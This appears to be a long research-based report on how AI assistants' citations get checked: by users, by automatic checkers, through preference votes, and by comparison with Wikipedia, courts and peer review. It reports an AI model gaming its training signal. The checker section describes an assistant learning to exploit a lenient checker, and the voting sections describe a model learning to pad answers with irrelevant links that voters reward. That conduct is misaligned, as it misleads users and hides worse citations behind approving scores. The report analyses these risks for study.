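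All the replies in the experiment were false, so any feature that made people more suspicious would have looked useful. A good check should also preserve trust in true answers, and testing that would require a chatbot that is sometimes right. People would tire of a compulsory button on every answer and might start pressing it without reading the result.

Other evidence also suggests that reminders to check do little. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a situation at once to see which ones affect people's choices. Prompts to verify did not make people more likely to do so, and Knor and colleagues warn that such prompts can even reduce critical scrutiny. Highly credible sources made people less likely to verify, while people who already doubted the information were more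 likely to.

### Confidence labels

The quickest design for the user is a verdict shown with the answer, such as a rating of the assistant's confidence. In the experiment for *When Should I Trust This?*, people saw a chatbot's answer with one of several indicators or none. The indicators included the words "high confidence" or "low confidence", a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, and source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree".

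Right and wrong answers both came in high-confidence and low-confidence versions, so the confidence indicator gave no information about whether an answer was correct. People still rated answers shown with high confidence as more accurate, at 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.62 for answers shown with low confidence. The gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was the same size.

The indicators' effect on trust disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. This is expected, since people who know the answer don't need a hint, but users outside the study don't get that correction. After the reveal, people who had seen a high-confidence label also lost more trust, on average, than people who had seen a low-confidence one.

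Confidence labels can also discourage checking. Interviewees disagreed about what "85% confident" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One participant took high confidence to mean the assistant had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The experiment used screenshots, so it couldn't measure whether people with that belief open fewer sources.

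### How accurate automatic citation checkers are

An automatic citation checker uses a language model to assess whether the cited page supports the claim. The software that researchers used to audit citations worked the same way.

The simplest checkers only test whether a link works. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their links and let them replace the broken ones before answering. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment, but most of those pages were probably real. A smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

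References without links are harder to check. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic search for the cited works agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because the databases it searched had gaps.

Judging support is harder still. Leung and colleagues found that the eight models they tested rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the claims that the researchers had altered, depending on the type of alteration. Half-truths, understatements and statements credited to the wrong person were the hardest to catch. But the models also rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations. Working back from the published scores gives these counts for the models at the two ends of that range:

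| Checker | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21 of 115 (18%) | 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 of 115 (47%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

Suppose a report has 100 citations and 70 of them are good. With these error rates, GPT-5.4 Mini would flag about 39 citations, including 13 good ones, and miss four bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B would flag about 62, including 33 good ones, and miss only one bad one. At 46 seconds per citation, a user would need about 30 minutes to check just the 39 flagged by GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 77 minutes for all 100, and would see about 26 of the 30 bad ones.

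False alarms become a bigger problem as assistants improve. If only five of the 100 citations were bad, GPT-5.4 Mini would flag about 22, and roughly four in five of those would be false alarms. Users might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

These rates come from one document full of deliberate errors, and newer models are probably more accurate. Other comparisons with human judgments also found many disagreements:

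- In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims. An AI judge agreed with them 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether the claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI was the more lenient.
- In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several AI judges agreed with one human annotator on 80–90% of claims. GPT-5.2 was too strict, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient.
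- *GANDR* (2026) describes a checker for legal answers that chooses between four verdicts. Two people with legal training gave the same verdict 88.5% of the time. Where they agreed, the checker matched them only 45.8% of the time, though it often recognised that a claim lacked full support.

Some checkers are too strict and others too lenient, so a user can't correct for a checker's errors without knowing which kind it is. The legal example suggests that a plain warning to look at a citation is more reliable than a diagnosis of what is wrong with it.

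### Trusting a second AI

An obvious objection to automatic checkers is that they add a second AI the user can't verify. A user who accepts a green tick without opening the source is still relying on an AI's judgment.

The usual reply is that comparing two texts is easier than answering the question. To write about heat pumps, an assistant has to find good evidence, understand it and combine it. A checker is given one passage and one sentence, and only has to decide whether the passage supports the sentence. People can also measure how often the checker is right, as in the comparisons above.

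The reply is strongest when the texts are short. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI judge only a claim and a few quotations. On a sample of 70 cases, it agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was lower in several of the studies with longer or more technical material. These studies also differ in other ways, but a checker is more likely to miss the relevant passage, or a later sentence that limits it, on a long page. Some comparisons also require knowledge of the subject, as with the claim about the CHEK2 gene.

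A fallible checker can still be useful. In the example of 100 citations, 70% were good, compared with about 93% of the 61 or so that GPT-5.4 Mini would have accepted. The homeowner has reason to trust the accepted citations more, though she would still have to judge the sources themselves.

Showing the evidence with the verdict lets users who doubt the verdict check it themselves. It also guards against persuasive explanations, which in Irons and colleagues' experiment led people to miss most of the errors. Showing the exact passage beside a tick takes up little more space than showing the tick alone.

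A checker can also become less reliable if developers use it to train the assistant. Leung and colleagues tested using their checkers' verdicts as training rewards, and they warn that a model trained with a lenient checker can learn to exploit its leniency. The assistant would then produce more of the bad citations that the checker accepts, so users would see more ticks even as the citations got worse. Developers could reduce this risk by showing users the verdicts of a different checker that wasn't used in training.

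## Whether individual checks add up to oversight

Suppose that an assistant gives 1,000 people a wrong answer with sources attached. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a source about a quarter of the time. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened one were right about 13 percentage points more often than those who had sources but ignored them. If the 1,000 people behave the same way, opening sources corrects

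1,000 × 0.25 × 0.128 = 32

of the wrong answers. If they open a source only 1% of the time, roughly the rate in browsing logs for Google's AI Overviews, it corrects

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.128 ≈ 1

Both figures assume that opening a source caused the improvement and would help people as much at home as in the experiment. The first assumption may overstate the benefit, because careful people probably open more sources. But even the larger gain of 17.5 points, measured against people who had no sources, raises the first figure only to 44. The benefit at home could be larger or smaller than in the experiment, because everyday questions are often easier but people at home have more distractions.

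Even the higher estimates leave most of the 1,000 people with a wrong answer. But a few catches could still protect many people if each one led to a correction that others benefited from. Suppose that all 1,000 people read the same wrong sentence and open its source 1% of the time. Each has a 0.128% chance of catching the error, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.00128)^1000 ≈ 72%

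On average, about 780 people would read the sentence before somebody caught the error. If a million people saw the sentence and 1% of them opened the source, most readers would be protected, provided that the person who caught the error could correct it for everyone who came later. Otherwise, catching it would help only that person. The calculation assumes that readers catch errors independently, so it is too optimistic for subtle errors that nearly everyone misses for the same reason.

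A user who catches a citation error could help other people in at least two ways. The user could rate the response, which could help train the assistant to cite better, or correct the error in public.

### What ratings teach a model

Developers often show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They use these votes to rank models and to train them. In a common form of training, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reason for a vote is generally unknown. The reward model has to infer what people like from thousands of votes, so it can learn to value good citations only if voters prefer them.

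Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes from the general public. For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a website could put their own questions to two anonymous AI search tools and vote for the better answer. This produced 12,652 votes on 13 models. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from head-to-head contests, to estimate which features went with winning. In simplified form, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

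P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γd))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two AI models, d is how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, on a normalised scale, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If γ is positive, people tended to prefer answers with more of the feature.

People tended to prefer answers with more citations (the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209). To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had an AI compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two models are equally strong, an answer with a one-unit advantage in supporting citations wins 57.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the same advantage in irrelevant citations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no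 significant effect.

These are correlations, and answer length may explain part of them, because people preferred longer answers, which tend to contain more citations of every kind. Voters may also have preferred some answers with irrelevant citations for good reasons, such as a clearer explanation. But if they had often opened the sources and voted against answers with bad citations, the two coefficients should have been further apart.

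A model trained on votes like these would learn to add links. An irrelevant link gets nearly as much approval as a supporting one and is easier to find. The votes would also do little to discourage the model from citing a page that contradicts its answer. Experiments have found that citations can slightly raise trust even when few people open them, and training on such votes could lead the assistant to produce this effect habitually.

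### What researchers' ratings teach

Researchers' votes followed a different pattern. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar site for questions about scientific literature and collected 20,832 votes. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena (public) | Coefficient in SciArena (researchers) |
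|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | See above |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The most important difference is that researchers tended to reject answers with citations that didn't support the claim, while the public tended to prefer them. Training a model on the researchers' votes would reward each supporting citation and penalize each bad one about as much, so padding an answer with loosely related links would lower its score.

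Expertise may explain only part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues gave both models in each contest the same retrieved papers and removed formatting such as bold text, which left voters with fewer distractions. People who ask about the scientific literature also care more about references than people who want a restaurant recommendation. Nobody seems to have tested whether members of the public would vote like the researchers if they had an hour of training and the same plain display.

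Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, leaving out ties and answers without citations. They controlled for which models wrote the answers, the type of question, and each answer's length and amount of unique content. They measured source variety by how evenly an answer spread its citations over different sources. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its source variety relative to the other answer increased by one standard deviation. It fell by 3.5 points when its number of citations relative to the other answer increased by one standard deviation.

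The second result seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations, probably because Hou and colleagues held variety constant. An answer with more citations but no more variety mostly cites the same papers again, so it takes longer to read without adding evidence.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second, much smaller set of 169 votes by researchers with PhD-level expertise. These researchers also penalised answers by about 10 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list, but a reader can see such a mismatch without opening any source. The votes don't show how often researchers read the cited papers, and Hou and colleagues warn that even experts can judge citations lazily. A model trained on these votes would learn to cite a range of papers, avoid repetition and keep its reference list tidy.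 It would learn to represent the papers accurately only to the extent that voters noticed misrepresentations.

Developers often replace human voters with AI judges to save money. Hou and colleagues tested four open models as judges, without access to the cited sources. On the SciArena answers, the judges favoured variety even more than the researchers did. On the smaller set, unlike the researchers, they didn't clearly penalise mismatched reference lists. In a further test, the team swapped the links in an answer's reference list so that titles no longer matched their addresses. This lowered the judges' preference for the answer by only 2–4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. Scrambling the words in the titles had a larger effect. Training an assistant on such judges' preferences would therefore reward references that look right, with little reward for making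 the links lead to the right place.

### Why voting drowns out the few who check

Voting is a poor way for a diligent minority to protect everyone else because each vote counts the same. Suppose that 56.7% of the voters who don't check prefer an answer with extra irrelevant citations, and that everyone who opens the sources votes against it. If a share c of the voters check, the answer receives

(1 − c) × 56.7%

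of the votes. With 1% checking, it still wins with 56%. It loses its majority only when about 12% of voters check and all of them vote against it.

Developers could reduce this problem by changing whose votes they count or what voters see. They could record who opened the sources and give those votes more weight, although those voters are not always right. Hou and colleagues suggest giving raters clear instructions about citations, along with tools that show the relevant passage. GopherCite's raters worked in roughly this way, with a verified quotation beside each answer. Raters would then check sources on behalf of ordinary users, which is how OpenAI used citations in WebGPT.

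### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia requires its articles to rest on reliable sources, but its readers hardly ever open them. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) examined how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views (0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). Of the 24 million different web addresses that articles cited, 93% received no clicks.

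Wikipedia readers clicked references more often in short, low-quality articles, which suggests that many of them wanted information the article lacked. Some may have been checking the article because its poor quality raised doubts, but that seems less likely. Readers clicked Wikipedia's references even less often than people in the Pew study clicked the sources in AI Overviews, though the measures differ. Few people seem to use the references in either place to check what they read.

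Piccardi and colleagues nevertheless describe Wikipedia as generally up to date and of high quality, and they credit its editors. They excluded editors from their logs, so the 0.29% doesn't show how often editors check sources. An editor who finds that a source doesn't support a sentence can rewrite it, and everyone who opens the article afterwards sees the new version. Other editors can reverse the change if it is wrong. A small group can therefore maintain an article for a very large number of readers who never check anything.

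Wikipedia is so large that even a tiny click rate produces many clicks. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), an overview of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports more than 14 million clicks on references in one month of 2019. But those clicks are spread very unevenly. About 83% of the articles that anyone opened had fewer than 300 views in the four weeks. At the average rate, an article with 300 views gets less than one visit that includes a click on a reference, and that click may not be on the faulty one. A mistake in an obscure article can easily last a long time unless an editor happens to check it.

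A chatbot's answer is usually even more obscure, because only one person sees it. If the homeowner discovers that the 40% saving on heating bills depended on insulation, she can tell the assistant and may get a corrected answer. But the next person who asks about heat pumps gets a newly written answer, which may contain the same mistake. Google's AI Overviews are a partial exception because many people may see similar text for a popular search, but a reader who finds an error still can't edit it. She can report it to Google, but the correction depends on whether someone there acts on her report.

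### How courts find invented citations

Courts have uncovered many AI-invented citations, mostly because someone other than the filer had a reason to check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. By late November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

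*Grimmer v. Citibank*, a Minnesota case, shows how the process works. A man without a lawyer filed a brief citing several court decisions that didn't exist. The bank's side looked them up and pointed this out in its reply. He admitted he had relied on an AI drafting tool and apologised. The court confirmed that several of the cases didn't exist but decided not to penalise him for the citations.

The bank had a strong motive to check, since discrediting the brief helped it win. The judge had to know whether the cases were real before relying on them. Both had the same fixed document and could look up each case in court records. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools that let anyone do this. Once somebody finds an invented case, the court can disregard it, reject the filing or fine the person responsible. In a Colorado case, a court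 fined a lawyer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs.

Motivated checkers sometimes find subtler errors too. Charlotin's database has separate labels for false quotations and misrepresented real cases. In a British immigration case, it lists one invented decision and four misrepresented ones. In *Choksi v IPS*, also in Britain, a lawyer's filing contained two invented cases and one misrepresented case, and the database lists Google's AI Overview as the source. Finding a misrepresented case requires reading the decision and comparing it with the claim, the step ordinary users most often skip.

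### People in court without a lawyer

Most of the people in the database have no legal training. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 entries from the United States in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Law360 Canada reports that 87 of 111 Canadian decisions about fictitious cases involved people without a lawyer.

These people had far more at stake than a casual user, and invented cases are among the easiest bad citations to catch, yet they still submitted them to a judge. One American plaintiff asked for permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", presumably to prove that his authorities were real. The court agreed, and Charlotin notes that the index contained more fabrications. A user can believe he has checked his sources when he hasn't, especially if he uses an AI tool to check them.

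The counts can't show how often people without lawyers fail to check their citations, because those who checked and deleted the fake ones don't appear in the database, and nobody knows how many there are. People without lawyers may also account for most entries because they use AI more, or because courts and opponents examine their filings more closely.

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, yet they appear hundreds of times in the same database. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 of the American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. That partly reflects how common small firms are in the United States. Pfefferkorn also suggests that lawyers in small firms have heavy caseloads and little support, so they may have less time to look up each cited case and nobody to do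 it for them.

### What the court records miss

As Law360 Canada points out, a count like the database's leaves out any fictitious case that gets past both parties and the judge. The 2,334 cases are strong evidence that courts can catch invented citations, but they don't show what share courts catch. That share is probably lower when both sides lack lawyers, because neither may know how to look up a case. Judges can also include false material in their own orders. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed one that contained false quotations from case law.

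New entries have become less frequent this year. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. That fits the decline in invented references elsewhere. But the count would also fall if errors shifted from invented cases to misrepresented ones and courts caught fewer of those, so the trend doesn't prove that filings have improved as much in other ways.

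Catching errors in court also takes time and money. Opponents have to hunt for cases that don't exist, often at their clients' expense, and judges have to write about them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes this as an added strain on courts that already have a backlog and too few judges. Some courts are trying to move the work back to the people who file. A rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires them to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

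### Why scientific papers keep their errors

Scientific papers seem less well protected than court filings, even though they have a fixed text, expert readers and a formal review before publication, because few reviewers have a strong motive to check the citations. For *GhostCite*, researchers used software to look up 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. They confirmed 739 invalid citations, of which 603 pointed to works they couldn't trace and the rest had errors such as a wrong title. About 1.07% of the papers contained at least one invalid citation. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

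The rise coincides with the spread of AI agents that can write whole sections, though the data can't prove that the agents caused it. The rate is low, at roughly one invalid citation in 3,000, but the software compared only titles, so it would have missed any real paper that an author had misrepresented. All of these citations had passed peer review.

The software flagged 2,530 citations as suspicious, and 16 people needed about a month to check them. More than half turned out to be valid. No reviewer has that much time for a single paper, which helps explain why most reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey didn't check references thoroughly.

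When researchers copy citations from one another or from a shared source, errors can spread as easily as corrections. A wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix appeared in 16 papers. The citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, supplies the same wrong title, and *GhostCite* suggests the error may have started there. In the *GhostCite* survey, 41.5% of respondents said they copied such ready-made entries without checking them.

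Even a reviewer who notices a suspicious reference may not tell anyone. When asked in the survey what they did about such references, 44.4% said they verified them privately or ignored them. More than nine in ten respondents thought authors were mainly responsible for the accuracy of citations, which is reasonable but leaves nobody else with a clear duty to check.

### What reviewers choose to check

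*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, a study from October 2026, reports interviews with 12 reviewers and a survey of 203 authors from two large computing conferences who had also reviewed papers. Respondents rated citations as important, but few verified nearly all the citations to work they didn't know. They put more effort into checking citations for a paper's methods than background citations. Lack of time was one obstacle, and 63.1% had trouble finding the exact passage that was supposed to support a claim.

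Conferences do little to make checking citations part of a reviewer's job. Of the 188 respondents who read the guidelines for reviewers, only 14 had seen detailed instructions on verifying citations, and about half had seen none. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey. Those who did were probably more interested in citations than most, so typical reviewers may check even less.

Having several reviewers doesn't help much if they all check the same things. Suppose a paper has 80 citations and each of three reviewers checks four of them. If they choose at random, they will check about 11 different citations between them. If they all pick the four that seem most important, the other 76 go unchecked. That may be a good use of their time, because an error in a key citation does the most damage. But everyone then relies on the same judgment about which citations matter. Users of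 an assistant have the same problem if they all open the first link.

The study also describes a much older failure that didn't involve AI. In 1980, a letter in a medical journal stated that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Researchers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. An analysis published in 2017 found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter was real and very short, and anyone who read it could have seen this limitation. Thousands of authors, reviewers and readers could have caught the mistake, but many of them probably assumed that someone else had read the letter.

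### What makes a few checkers enough

Wikipedia and the courts both correct errors even though most people don't check for them. In both, many people rely on the same fixed text, somebody is motivated to check it, and that person has a way to get it corrected. Science usually has a shared text but often lacks someone motivated to check it. Private answers from an assistant typically lack at least two of these three conditions.

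| | Do people share one text? | Who has a reason to check? | What can a person who finds an error do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Yes, until someone edits it | Volunteer editors | Correct it for every later reader |
| Court filing | Yes | The opponent and the judge | Expose it, and the court can reject or penalise it |
| Scientific paper | Yes | Few people, and often nobody | Tell the editors or authors, though many don't |
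| Assistant's private answer | No | The user, if the answer matters to her | Stop relying on it or report it to the company |

Auditors can supply part of what individual checks lack. Researchers auditing AI Overviews collected thousands of answers, so they had a fixed text to examine, and their purpose was to find errors. They could publish what they found, but only Google could change its system. Developers can act on such findings quickly when the remedy is simple. For example, giving models a tool to test their own links nearly eliminated broken ones in the experiment by Rao and colleagues. A model's tendency to overstate what a page says is harder to fix, because correcting one answer doesn't necessarily improve the next.

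Ordinary users could help if the company behind an assistant collected the errors they catch. Suppose the assistant gives 20 million answers with citations, 5% of the answers are wrong, and users open a source 1% of the time. They would open a source behind 10,000 wrong answers and, with the gain of 12.8 points, catch 1,280 errors. If one in ten of those users reported the error, the company would receive 128 correct reports. Nearly all the people with wrong answers would still be misled, but 128 examples could be very useful to the company.

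Users will also report right answers by mistake. They will open a source behind 190,000 of the 19 million right answers. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could read the whole source wrongly rejected about 9% of the right answers. At that rate, if users reported one in ten of the answers they rejected, the company would receive 1,710 mistaken reports, and only about 7% of all reports would be correct. People in that experiment were looking for errors, so everyday users may raise fewer false alarms. But even if they wrongly rejected only 1% of right answers, mistaken reports would still outnumber correct ones by 190 to 128. Someone with the time and skill to check would have to go through the reports.

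A company could sort users' reports more easily when many concern the same claim and page. If hundreds of people asked who runs PayPal and the assistant kept citing the same outdated article, a handful of reports might reveal the problem, and fixing it would help everyone who asked later. A mistake that appears only once, such as a misplaced number in one person's long research document, would produce at most one report, which would look no different from a false alarm. Only the person who asked the question would have a realistic chance of catching that mistake.
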